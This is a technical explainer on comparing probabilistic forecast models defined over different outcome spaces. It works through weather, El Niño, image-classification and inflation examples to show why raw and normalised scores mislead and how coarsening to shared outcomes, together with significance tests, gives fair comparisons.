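# Scoring and comparing predictive models defined over different outcome spaces

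## Different outcome spaces and why raw scores mislead

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible result, such as 70% that tomorrow will be dry and 30% that it will be wet. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the actual result into a number. The average of these numbers over many occasions measures how well a model or a person predicts. The practice developed in meteorology, where *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed one of the best-known scores for forecasts of rain. Economists, psychologists and machine learning researchers have since adopted it.

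Comparing two models this way is simple when both assign probabilities to the same set of outcomes, but often they do not. For example, one weather model distinguishes dry from wet, while another distinguishes dry, rain and snow. The weather services of two countries use different sea temperatures to separate normal from El Niño conditions. Two language models split the same text into pieces of different lengths and predict one piece at a time. In each case the scores measure performance on different tasks, so the better model can get the worse score.

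Some writers treat a score as a reward and others as a penalty. All scores below are penalties unless marked otherwise, so lower is better.

### Outcome spaces and partitions

A model's outcome space is the set of mutually exclusive results to which it assigns probabilities. Two outcome spaces are easier to compare as partitions of the same possibilities. A partition puts every possibility in exactly one group, called a cell. One partition is finer than another, and the other is coarser, if each cell of the first lies inside a single cell of the second. For example, the partition into dry, rain and snow is finer than the partition into dry and wet, because rain and snow both lie inside wet.

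Coarsening a forecast means converting it from a finer partition to a coarser one, which requires only addition. For each coarse cell A, p(A) is the sum of p(x) over the finer outcomes x in A. For example, a model that assigns 0.25 to rain and 0.25 to snow implicitly assigns 0.5 to wet.

Extending a forecast, the opposite of coarsening it, means dividing a coarse cell's probability among the finer outcomes inside it. This requires knowing each finer outcome's share, which the coarse forecast does not contain. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes a manager deciding whether to install new software. An expert gives the new system a 45% chance of exceeding its target, 30% of meeting it, 5% of a minor failure and 20% of a major one. Coarsened to success and failure, the forecast becomes 75% and 25%. A manager who sees only those two figures and splits each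 evenly gets 12.5% for a major failure instead of 20%. This error leads the manager to install the new system, although the expert's full probabilities favour keeping the old one.

Hudson and colleagues write that there is "no best practice" for choosing a partition, so mismatches between models are to be expected. These mismatches take several forms.

In the simplest case, the outcome spaces are nested, meaning that one divides the outcomes more finely than the other. For example, one model might forecast dry, rain or snow, and another only dry or wet. Adding the first model's probabilities for rain and snow gives its probability of wet.

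Partitions can also cross, so that neither is finer. *Assessing probabilistic predictions of ENSO phase and intensity* (Tippett, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2017) describes an example. The US Climate Prediction Center and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology both sort the surface temperature of the equatorial Pacific into La Niña (cool), neutral and El Niño (warm), but the American boundaries lie 0.5 °C either side of normal and the Australian ones 0.8 °C. A month at 0.6 °C above normal is therefore El Niño under the American definition and neutral under the Australian one. The three probabilities for one set of categories don't determine the three for the other.

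Any two partitions have a common coarsening, the most detailed partition that is at least as coarse as both. For a nested pair, it is the coarser of the two. For the El Niño pair, the wide Australian neutral band overlaps all three American categories, so all the categories merge into a single cell and the common coarsening is useless.

A third kind of mismatch arises when one model gives a probability density over a continuous quantity and the other gives probabilities for bins. A density is probability per unit, so it can exceed 1, and its value depends on the unit. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over a range of half a degree Celsius. Its density there is 2 per degree, so an outcome in that range scores minus the base-2 logarithm of 2, which is −1. In Fahrenheit the same range is 0.9 degrees wide, so the density is about 1.11 and the score becomes −0.15, although the forecast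 is the same. A binned model that puts probability 1 on the correct bin scores 0, so the density model gets the better (lower) raw score in either unit.

### Scoring rules

Let the outcome space have K outcomes, let p₁, …, p_K be the forecast probabilities, and let y be the outcome that happens. The log score is

−log₂ p_y,

minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat. A forecast of 1 for the actual outcome scores 0, a forecast of one half scores 1 bit, and a forecast of 0 scores infinity.

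The Brier score is

(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_K − o_K)²,

where o_k is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for all others. In this form, which is Brier's own, it runs from 0 for a certain and correct forecast to 2 for a certain and wrong one. For two outcomes the two squared terms are equal, and many writers keep only one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, for example, give the binary score as (p − y)², which is half of Brier's figure. Anyone who sets a two-outcome score from one publication beside a three-outcome score from another should check for this first.

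Both scores are strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to one minus the probability given to what happened. Suppose this rule is used to score forecasts of whether a fair die will show a six. Figures in the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, imply that the honest forecast of about 17% has an average penalty of 0.28, whereas a forecast of 5% has an average penalty of only 0.20, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Brier wanted to prevent this, having seen forecasters respond to verification schemes by "hedging" or "playing the system".

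Now let q₁, …, q_K be the true probabilities. The expected score of a forecast p is the average of its scores over the outcomes, each weighted by its true probability; write it S(p, q). Waghmare and Ziegel split this into two parts:

S(p, q) = H(q) + d(p, q).

Here H(q) = S(q, q), called the entropy, is the expected score of a forecast that states the true probabilities. The remainder d(p, q), usually called the divergence or, more plainly, the excess score, is how much worse a forecast's expected score is because it differs from the true probabilities. For a strictly proper rule, it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

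For the log score, H(q) = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k, and the excess score is Σ q_k log₂(q_k / p_k). For the Brier score, H(q) = 1 − Σ q_k², and the excess score is Σ (p_k − q_k)².

In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart, and so gave the same probability every time, could score no better than 0.42, by giving 30%. Giving 20% every time would have scored 0.44. If the observed frequency stands in for the true probability, that 0.44 consists of an entropy of 0.42 and an excess score of 0.02.

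### The dry, rain and snow example

Suppose the true probabilities on every day of some season are 0.5 for dry, 0.25 for rain and 0.25 for snow. The fine model assigns exactly these probabilities. The coarse model distinguishes only dry from wet, and it assigns 0.7 to dry and 0.3 to wet when the true probability of each is 0.5.

The fine model scores 1 bit on a dry day and 2 bits on a rainy or snowy day. Half the days are dry, so its expected log score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The coarse model scores −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 bits on a dry day and −log₂ 0.3 = 1.737 bits on a rainy or snowy day, so its expected log score is 1.126 bits.

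The Brier score gives the same ranking. The fine model scores 0.375 on dry days and 0.875 on the others, an average of 0.625. The coarse model scores 0.18 on dry days and 0.98 on wet ones, an average of 0.58.

So the exactly correct model scores worse than the incorrect one on both measures. More data will not help, because these are expected values and the averages only get closer to them as the record grows.

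Coarsening the fine model's forecast to dry/wet reverses the result. Its probabilities for rain and snow add up to 0.5 for wet, which gives it a log loss of 1 bit and a Brier score of 0.5.

| Model | Outcomes scored | Expected log score (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | dry, rain, snow | 1.500 | 0.625 |
| Coarse | dry, wet | 1.126 | 0.580 |
| Fine, coarsened | dry, wet | 1.000 | 0.500 |

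The last two rows refer to the same task, on which the fine model does better by 0.126 bits and 0.08. These differences are the coarse model's excess scores.

### Why the coarse model gets the better number

The raw scores mislead because they include the entropy of each model's partition. The fine model's 1.5 bits are entirely entropy, the expected score of a perfect forecast of dry, rain and snow. The coarse model's 1.126 bits consist of 1 bit of entropy and 0.126 bits of error. It gets the lower score because its partition has 0.5 bits less entropy, which outweighs its error.

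Merging outcomes always makes the task easier in this sense, or at least never harder. Under the Brier score the arithmetic is short. Merging two cells with true probabilities a and b replaces a² + b² by (a + b)² in the sum of squares, which lowers the entropy by 2ab. For rain and snow this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125, the gap between 0.625 and 0.5. Under the log score the drop is half a bit, the cost of telling rain from snow on the half of all days that are wet. (This exact split into a coarse part and a within-cell part is a special property of the log score, which Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, adopt as an axiom.)

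In the extreme case, merging dry and wet as well leaves a single outcome, "there will be weather". Every model gives it probability 1 and it always happens, so every model gets a perfect score of 0. Hudson and colleagues note that all predictions are the same on this coarsest partition. If a competition ranked entrants by raw score and let them choose their own outcomes, an entrant could win by choosing this one, without knowing anything about the weather.

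Comparing excess scores would remove the entropy, but it has two problems. The excess score depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows outside invented examples. It is also relative to the model's own partition. Suppose another three-outcome model for the same season gives dry 0.5, rain 0.4 and snow 0.1. Its probabilities for dry and wet are exactly right, but its errors about rain and snow give it an excess log score of 0.161 bits. The coarse model's excess is only 0.126 bits, even though its probabilities for dry and wet are wrong and it doesn't distinguish rain from snow. Whether a model deserves credit for predicting the finer outcomes at all is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.

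### Why dividing by the number of outcomes does not repair this

If more outcomes mean a higher score, dividing by their number, K, is an obvious correction, but it causes problems when used to compare forecasts over different outcome spaces. Papers already differ on whether to divide. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 paper that presents a benchmark for forecasts by language models, divides each question's Brier score by the number of possible outcomes. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which also evaluates AI forecasters, keeps the full sum. Either convention gives a fair comparison as long as all systems answer the same questions. The choice then only changes how much weight questions with many options carry in the average.

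A second remedy is to divide a model's score by that of a uniform forecast, which gives each of the K outcomes the same probability. A uniform forecast always has a log score of log₂ K. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), another benchmark for AI forecasters, gives its Brier score as 1 − 1/K.

Both remedies work for the log and Brier scores in the example above, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Dividing the log score by K gives 0.5 for the fine model and 0.563 for the coarse model. Dividing it by the uniform forecast's score gives 0.946 and 1.126.

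In a wetter season, the true chances are dry 0.1, rain 0.45 and snow 0.45. The fine model is again exact, and the coarse model is again wrong, giving dry 0.2 and wet 0.8. The fine model is better on dry/wet, with 0.469 bits against 0.522 and a Brier score of 0.18 against 0.20, but the coarse model ranks first by a wide margin on all four normalised scores.

| Season and model | Log score ÷ K | Log score ÷ uniform | Brier score ÷ K | Brier score ÷ uniform |
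|---|---|---|---|---|
| First season, fine | 0.500 | 0.946 | 0.208 | 0.938 |
| First season, coarse | 0.563 | 1.126 | 0.290 | 1.160 |
| Wetter season, fine | 0.456 | 0.864 | 0.195 | 0.878 |
| Wetter season, coarse | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

In the wetter season, nine days in ten are wet, so predicting dry or wet is easy, but predicting rain or snow is as hard as predicting a coin toss. The fine model has to distinguish rain from snow on all those wet days, and adjusting its score for the change from K = 2 to K = 3 does not make up for the added difficulty.

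This problem affects scores in actual use, such as the Baseline score on Metaculus. For multiple-choice questions, that score is 100 times one minus the ratio of the forecaster's log score to that of a uniform forecast, so a perfect and certain forecast gets 100 and a uniform one gets 0. In the wetter season, the exact three-outcome model would average 13.6 points and the mistaken two-outcome model 47.8. For continuous questions, which use densities, Metaculus divides by a constant it chose empirically to make average scores roughly match those on yes/no questions. This makes the scores similar but doesn't make the tasks equally hard. Metaculus's Peer score avoids the problem by comparing each forecaster with the others on the same question.

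Dividing by K can also unfairly favour the more detailed model. In the first season, a perfect coarse model would give dry 0.5 and wet 0.5, and its Brier score divided by 2 would be 0.25. A model that knows nothing and gives dry, rain and snow a third each has a Brier score of 0.667, which divided by 3 is 0.222, better than the perfect coarse model's score. The effect is stronger with ten outcomes, where even the worst possible forecast, which assigns probability 1 to an outcome that doesn't occur, scores only 2/10 = 0.2.

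The underlying fault is that K is only the number of outcomes, whereas entropy depends on how probability is spread over them, so two partitions with the same K can have very different entropies. For example, the Pacific temperature might have a 50% chance of being within 0.5 °C of normal and a 70% chance of being within 0.8 °C, with the rest divided evenly between warm and cool. A forecast that gives the true probabilities then has an expected score of 1.5 bits in the American categories and 1.18 bits in the Australian ones. Because both have three outcomes, dividing by K or by the uniform forecast's score doesn't change the ranking.

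Raw scores can also mislead when every model has two outcomes (K = 2). *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) compares a biased model for osteoporosis with a perfect model for smoking. The biased model has the better (lower) median Brier score, 0.064 compared with 0.168.

A better divisor would reflect how common each outcome is. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) divides the Brier score by that of the best naive system, which always forecasts the base rate, or overall frequency, of each outcome. This ranks the models correctly in both seasons above because every day has the same chances, so the base rates are the perfect forecast. This divisor also fails when forecasts vary from day to day, as real ones do.

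Suppose that half of all days are dry, a quarter rainy and a quarter snowy. A fine-grained model predicts dry or wet with certainty and is always right, but on wet days it gives rain and snow even odds. Its log score averages 0.5 bits, against 1.5 bits for the base rates, a ratio of 0.333. A coarse model predicts only dry or wet, and each day it gives the correct outcome a probability of 95%. Its log score averages 0.074 bits, against 1 bit for the base rates, a ratio of 0.074. The fine-grained model is better at predicting dry or wet and also gives accurate odds for rain and snow, yet its ratio, where lower is better, is more than four times as high.

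Tippett and colleagues showed how the number of categories affects skill scores in their study of El Niño forecasts with three, five and seven nested categories. The ignorance skill score is one minus the ratio of a forecast's log score to that of the base rates. However skilful the forecasts are, it falls toward zero as categories are added, because the base rates' log score grows without limit while the amount by which any real forecast improves on it levels off. If skill is measured by the difference between the two log scores instead, reliable forecasts appear more skilful as categories are added. The ranked probability skill score stayed fairly steady, but it requires categories with a natural order, so it can be used for temperature bands but not for dry, rain and snow.

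Rescaling a forecast's score against that of a reference forecast has another drawback. The resulting skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They say that scores can be compared directly only if they refer to "exactly the same set of situations", because otherwise differences in how predictable the events are will mix with differences in how well the forecasters predict. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, interprets its Brier scores only within each task because outcome frequencies and the number of answer categories both affect the reference losses.

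## Scoring both models on the outcomes they share

In the dry, rain and snow example, coarsening the fine model's forecast put both models on the same task and reversed their ranking. The same procedure works for any two models whose partitions have a useful common coarsening. The evaluator adds up each model's probabilities within each shared cell, notes which cell the outcome fell in, and applies one proper scoring rule to both forecasts. The evaluator then subtracts one score from the other on each occasion and averages the differences. The entropy term is the same in both expected scores, so it cancels, and the expected difference is the gap between the models' excess scores on the shared outcomes.

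To find the common coarsening of two partitions that are not nested, the evaluator starts with any cell of one partition and keeps adding overlapping cells from either partition until the group stops growing. That group is one cell of the common coarsening, and the evaluator repeats the process with whatever is left. If the cells are bands on a scale, such as temperature ranges, the evaluator can just keep the boundaries that both models use.

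Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can still rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true chance of snow is always 10%, and one model forecasts 1% while another forecasts 25%. The 1% forecast does better on the Brier score, with an excess of 0.016 against 0.045. The 25% forecast does better on the log score, with an excess of 0.105 bits against 0.208, because the log score heavily penalises a 1% forecast on days when it snows. The evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

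### Why the coarsened score is still proper

Coarsening is one way of transforming a forecast and an outcome before scoring them. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, prove that any such transformation keeps a proper rule proper. Let T be a function that assigns to each detailed outcome y a simpler result T(y), as when rain and snow both become wet. If Y is a random outcome with distribution F, write T(F) for the distribution of T(Y). For a coarsening, T(F) is just the list of summed probabilities. The transformed score is

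S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y)).

Suppose the true distribution is G. The transformed outcome then has distribution T(G), so a forecast F has the expected transformed score S(T(F), T(G)), with the forecast written first and the truth second. Because S is proper,

S(T(G), T(G)) ≤ S(T(F), T(G)).

The left-hand side is the expected transformed score of a forecaster who reports G. No other report does better, so S_T is proper.

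If S is strictly proper, the two sides are equal only when T(F) = T(G). When T is one-to-one, this implies F = G, so the transformed score is also strictly proper. A coarsening is not one-to-one, so every forecast that gives each group of merged outcomes the correct total probability has the same expected score as the true distribution.

In the first season, for example, the model that gave rain 0.4 and snow 0.1 ties with the perfect model on dry/wet. So does a model that gives dry 0.5, rain 0.5 and snow 0, although its log score on all three outcomes would become infinite on the first snowy day. The coarsened score is still strictly proper for the probabilities of dry and wet, but it doesn't measure how well a model divides wet days between rain and snow.

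The same gap appears when developers train a model on such a score. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) derives the gradient for a classifier whose fine-class probabilities are summed before scoring, and finds that it is the same for every fine class within the correct coarse class. Training therefore raises the probabilities of those fine classes together and does nothing directly to separate them. The paper adds loss terms to separate them.

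A one-to-one transformation of the outcomes can change which of two imperfect forecasts scores better, even though it loses no information. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows this for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common score for numerical quantities. The CRPS integrates the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the absolute error. Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second, and one model forecast 7 while another forecast 12.5. The second model is closer, with an error of 2.5 against 3. Wind power grows with the cube of speed, and on the cubed scale the first model is closer, with an error of 657 against 953. Comparing two models by CRPS therefore requires a common scale as well as common outcomes. Under the log score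 for densities, a change of scale adds the same amount to both models' scores, so the difference between them stays the same.

### Combining several shared quantities

Models often share more than one quantity worth scoring. Two rainfall models might both imply probabilities for the total over a river basin, the wettest point in it, and the fraction of its area above some threshold. To combine such quantities, Pic and colleagues transform the forecast and outcome separately for each one, score each result with a proper scoring rule, and add the scores with non-negative weights.

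The sum is proper because an honest forecast minimises the expected score on every term. It is strictly proper if any term with positive weight is strictly proper for the full forecast, but it can also be strictly proper when no single term is. For example, if the outcomes are dry, rain and snow, the sum could combine a Brier score for dry against wet with one for snow against no snow. Neither is strictly proper for all three outcomes, but a forecast that minimises both expected scores must have the right probabilities for dry and snow, and therefore for rain. The CRPS has the same structure, since it integrates the Brier scores for exceeding every possible threshold.

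Two of the scores in the journal version, *Aggregation-and-transformation-based scoring rules* (Pic, 2025), use patches of a map. One applies the CRPS to the average value over each patch. The other takes the squared error of the predicted fraction of locations in the patch where the value exceeds a threshold. Both give credit to a forecast that puts a storm in the right region but slightly off its exact location. Meteorologists use the same kind of transformation, called upscaling, when they average a fine weather grid onto a coarser one before scoring.

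The ranking of models can depend on which quantity is scored. Pic and colleagues simulated 500 weather-like fields on a 20 × 20 grid, repeated the experiment ten times, and compared the true distribution with four flawed forecasts. One had a biased mean, one was too spread out, one was too narrow, and one had the wrong shape. The four scored about the same under the CRPS. Among them, the forecast that was too spread out scored best on the probability of exceeding 0.5, and the biased forecast scored best on the probability of exceeding 1. The true distribution came first throughout, as propriety requires, but real competitions seldom include it. A weighted sum of the scores gives a single ranking, but that ranking depends on the weights chosen, and terms measured on larger scales can dominate the sum.

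### Partitions that cross

Suppose two models forecast temperature in degrees Celsius. One has boundaries at 0, 10 and 20, and the other at 0, 15 and 20. They share only the boundaries at 0 and 20, so the common coarsening has three cells: below 0, from 0 to 20, and above 20.

| Model | Below 0 | Middle bands | Above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries 0, 10, 20 | 0.1 | 0.3 (0–10), 0.5 (10–20) | 0.1 |
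| Boundaries 0, 15, 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 (0–15), 0.2 (15–20) | 0.1 |
| Either model, coarsened | 0.1 | 0.8 (0–20) | 0.1 |

After coarsening, the two forecasts are identical and get the same score whatever happens, although the original forecasts may differ on where in the middle range the temperature will fall. In a climate where the temperature nearly always lies between 0 and 20, even a long record would do little to show which model is better. If the models produce a full distribution or simulated temperatures before binning, the evaluator can rebin that output using the same boundaries for both, but this isn't possible with published bin probabilities alone.

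Some pairs of models have no shared outcomes to score. If one model forecasts rain or no rain and another forecasts freezing or not freezing, either temperature outcome can occur with either rain outcome, so all the cells merge into one, as with the El Niño categories, and nothing is left to compare. More generally, two yes/no forecasts have a useful common coarsening only if they concern the same question. Forecasts of snow and of freezing would not meet this condition even if snow fell only in freezing weather. The probability of snow should then be no higher than the probability of freezing, but the two models would still be forecasting different events.

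Comparing the rain model with the freezing model requires a joint model, which gives probabilities for all four combinations of rain and freezing. The separate forecasts do not determine these probabilities. If rain has a probability of 0.3 and freezing 0.4, the probability of both together can be anything from 0 to 0.3. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023), which deals with forecasts of counts, fills a similar gap in one of its benchmark methods by assuming independence and multiplying the probabilities, which here would give 0.12. But rain and temperature are seldom independent, so a score on the four combinations would partly measure that assumption. Each model would also need its own joint forecast, because a single one built from both models would not show which was better.

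### Class labels at different levels of a hierarchy

Machine learning has many nested outcome spaces. For example, one image classifier may assign probabilities to species and another only to genera, the groups to which species belong. Their common coarsening is the set of genera, so the evaluator sums the first classifier's species probabilities within each genus.

Many evaluations instead use accuracy, the share of images for which the model's top answer is correct. Accuracy can depend on whether the evaluator picks the top answer before or after adding up the species probabilities in each genus. Suppose a classifier gives 0.4 to one species in genus A and 0.3 to each of two species in genus B. Its top species belongs to A, but its top genus is B, which totals 0.6. An evaluator who takes the top species and looks up its genus would record the answer A. To use the classifier's whole forecast,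 the evaluator should add up the probabilities in each genus and then pick the genus with the highest total.

*Beyond Flat Labels* (2026) reports the accuracy of species classifiers at each taxonomic level and the average over levels. Its test procedure moves down the levels, restricting the choices at each one to groups inside the group the model just chose. A correct choice of family leaves fewer genera to choose from, which can raise accuracy at the next level, but a wrong choice makes every later answer wrong. Species accuracy therefore depends on this procedure as well as on the classifier, and it is not comparable with accuracy from a test that offers all species at once.

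Models that answer a separate question at each level can contradict themselves, for example by naming the right species but the wrong family. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) counts an image as correct only if the model is right at every level. The resulting accuracy is lower than accuracy on the finest labels by the share of images for which the model got the finest label right but a higher one wrong. Summed probabilities always agree across levels, which prevents such contradictions.

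Free-text answers pose a different problem because the model chooses how specific to be. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this with hierarchical precision and recall, which compare the path from the top of the taxonomy to the model's answer with the path to the true label. Precision is the share of the answer's path that lies on the true path, and recall is the share of the true path that the answer's path covers. Their harmonic mean gives a single score, where higher is better.

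Suppose a photograph shows a song thrush, whose path in the taxonomy is animal, bird, thrush, song thrush. The answer "bird" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a combined score of 0.67. The answer "blackbird", which is another kind of thrush, has a precision and recall of 0.75 each, so its combined score is 0.75, higher than that of the correct but vaguer answer. Adding or removing a level of the taxonomy would change both combined scores, much as K affected the normalised scores above. These measures give partial credit in a reasonable way, but they also fix how much weight detail gets. Scoring both answers at the level of "bird" would avoid this.

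### Training on fine labels and adding up

In tests on neural networks, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) found in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* that either a fine model or a coarse model can do better on the coarse outcomes. The fine model might do better because it learned from more information, or the coarse model might because its developers fitted it to exactly this task.

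Their explanation starts from the log score, which is also the usual training loss for classifiers. If a model gives probability p to the correct fine class and P to the whole coarse class containing it, then

−log p = −log P − log(p/P).

For instance, a forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.4 and wet a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 1.32 bits on a rainy day, of which 1 bit is for wet and 0.32 is for rain given wet. Training on coarse labels minimises only the first term, while training on fine labels minimises the sum and may raise the first term if that lowers the second by more. When data are scarce, though, many settings of the network fit the coarse labels equally well, and the second term can steer training toward one that generalises better.

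Pirovano and colleagues took eight classes from each of several standard image collections and divided them into two groups of four. They trained one network to predict the eight classes and another to predict the two groups, then measured how accurately each identified the group. With small networks and images of cursive Japanese characters, training on the eight classes gave better results when there were few training images, but training on the two groups did better when there were more. Larger networks did better when trained on the eight classes. A task of predicting forest type from map data showed the same transition.

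The benefit of fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. Separating cats and dogs from cars and trucks does not require telling a cat from a dog, and the network trained on fine labels never did better at it. When the researchers grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, telling a cat from a dog became necessary, and fine labels helped consistently. They use "boundary redundancy" to mean the share of fine distinctions that the coarse task does not need. They could measure it exactly only in an artificial dataset of points on concentric circles, where more redundancy again meant less benefit from fine labels.

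This qualifies earlier, more optimistic work such as *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), which reported higher coarse accuracy and more efficient use of training data. The effects of size may not carry over to current large models. Pirovano and colleagues did not test transformers, and they saw a transition in the opposite direction, which they did not explain, in AlexNet, a deeper image network with many more parameters than training images. They suggest giving the within-class term a weight between 0 and 1, tuned to the dataset, but did not test this.

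### Summing component forecasts or forecasting the total

Economists have studied a related choice for decades. To forecast inflation, a central bank can forecast the overall price index directly, or it can forecast the prices of food, energy, services and so on and add up the results, which is called bottom-up forecasting. These forecasts are usually single expected values, and bottom-up forecasting adds quantities, whereas coarsening adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

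Bottom-up forecasting of a full distribution, unlike coarsening, always needs a joint model of the components. Suppose each of two shops sells either nothing or one item, with equal probability. The expected total is 1 whether or not their sales are related. If the sales are independent, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, but if they always match, it is 0 or 2 with probability 0.5 each.

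For expected values, Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, separate the value of information from the value of forecasting each component. Let y be the total, J the past values of the total, and I a larger body of information that also includes the components' past values. The error of the best forecast from J is

y − E[y | J] = (y − E[y | I]) + (E[y | I] − E[y | J]).

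The two terms on the right are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error from J exceeds the one from I by the average square of the second term. More detailed information therefore never increases the mean squared error of a forecaster who knows the true process. But expectations add, so if y = y₁ + y₂, then E[y | I] = E[y₁ | I] + E[y₂ | I]. A direct forecast of the total that uses the components' history is therefore as good as the sum of the component forecasts.

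In practice, forecasters must estimate the process from limited data, so the guarantee no longer holds. Hendry and Hubrich compared methods on euro area inflation, using five price components and monthly data from 1992 to 2001. One month ahead, the most accurate forecast came from a model that predicted overall inflation directly and included automatically selected components. Twelve months ahead, a simple model using only past overall inflation did best. Bottom-up forecasts did poorly at twelve months partly because shocks pushed several components the same way, so the errors in the component forecasts did not cancel.

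Later work has not shown that any one method is best in general. Luetkepohl (2009), in *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables*, reviews the classical efficiency results and the complications that invalidate them, and Bermingham (2011) says the choice is generally accepted to be an empirical one. *Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate* (2010) uses simulations and US inflation data from before and after 1984 to support including component data in the model of the total. It attributes differences in accuracy to misspecified models and estimation error, which selecting fewer variables can reduce.

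According to *Dynamic principal component regression for forecasting functional time series* (2019), bottom-up forecasting works well when the most detailed series have a strong signal but may fail when they are noisy or incomplete. Reconciliation instead forecasts every level separately, then adjusts the forecasts so that they add up.

The usefulness of detail can also change over time. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used tens of thousands of individual UK price quotes a month, from 1996 to 2024, to forecast overall inflation directly. Before 2020, a benchmark based only on past inflation forecast better at every horizon from 1 to 24 months. After 2020, when inflation became volatile, the detailed forecast was better at nearly every horizon. A bottom-up model's worse performance in calm years is therefore weak evidence about how it would do after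 a large shock.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

A difference in average score over a limited number of cases may be due to luck. The usual tests for this use the difference in score on each case, because some cases are hard for every model and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation.

In the main example, the coarse model's score minus the coarsened fine model's is −0.485 bits on a dry day and +0.737 bits on a wet one. Each kind of day has probability one half, so the difference has mean 0.126 and standard deviation 0.611. The standard error of its average over n independent days is 0.611/√n, so the mean difference equals two standard errors when n is about 95.

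Even then, the observed average would fall short of two standard errors in roughly half of such records, because chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The evaluator needs about 190 days to have an 80% chance of passing two standard errors. That figure is for a coarse model that is wrong by 20 percentage points every day, and smaller errors would take much longer to detect.

Wet days tend to follow wet days, which makes successive differences correlated. The test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995 allows for this. It divides the mean difference by √(V/n), where

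V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ_k is the covariance between differences k days apart. In a large sample from a stable process, the ratio follows a standard normal distribution if the models are equally accurate. If the correlation between neighbouring days were 0.3 and shrank by the same factor with each further day, the 95 days would become about 175. Small samples make the test unreliable, and for that reason Hendry and Hubrich did not apply such tests to their inflation forecasts.

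A full-sample average can also hide a period in which the forecast that is worse on average was better. Chen and colleagues developed a scan test that searches all sufficiently long intervals and all forecasting distances for the combination in which a chosen forecast most clearly outperforms its rival. Searching so many intervals would turn up large differences by chance, so they use simulation to find how large the maximum must be to count as evidence. The test detected a period of outperformance for the detailed price data.

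Conventional tests also assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the result every day and stops at the first significant one will declare a winner too often. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) provides tests that remain valid under continuous checking. The method produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, with a 95% probability that they all contain the true average difference at their respective times.

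It also yields an e-process, which works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that one forecaster is better. If that forecaster is not better, the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1, no matter when the betting stops. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 is significant at the 5% level whenever it occurs.

The conclusion we can draw from such a test depends on the hypothesis it rejects. An earlier anytime-valid test by Henzi and Ziegel tests the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as another on every occasion. Rejecting this shows only that the other forecaster was better at least once, which is hardly surprising for two unrelated forecasters. Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is at least as good on average up to the present, which is closer to what most people mean by a better forecaster.

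Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Under the Brier score, the confidence sequence favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game onward. The sequence's main guarantee requires a score with a fixed maximum, such as the Brier score. For unbounded scores, such as the log score, Choe and Ramdas offer one version that holds only approximately, in large samples, and another that rescales the score differences.

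## How scores change when outcomes are split or merged

Scoring two models on their shared outcomes is fair, but it leaves out how the finer model divided probability within each of those outcomes. How much this changes the score depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, a detailed forecast's score is the sum of a score for the coarse outcome and a score for the detail within it. No other well-behaved rule splits this way. The Brier score doesn't, and merging outcomes can even increase a model's Brier error.

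### The splitting rule

Suppose a forecast gives probability p(A) to a cell A and p(x) to an outcome x inside it. The conditional probability of x, meaning its probability if A occurs, is p(x | A) = p(x)/p(A). Rearranging this and taking minus the logarithm gives the identity used above to compare training on fine and coarse labels:

−log p(x) = −log p(A) − log p(x | A).

The fine score equals the coarse score plus the score of the forecast within the cell that occurred. How the forecast divided probability within the other cells does not affect the result.

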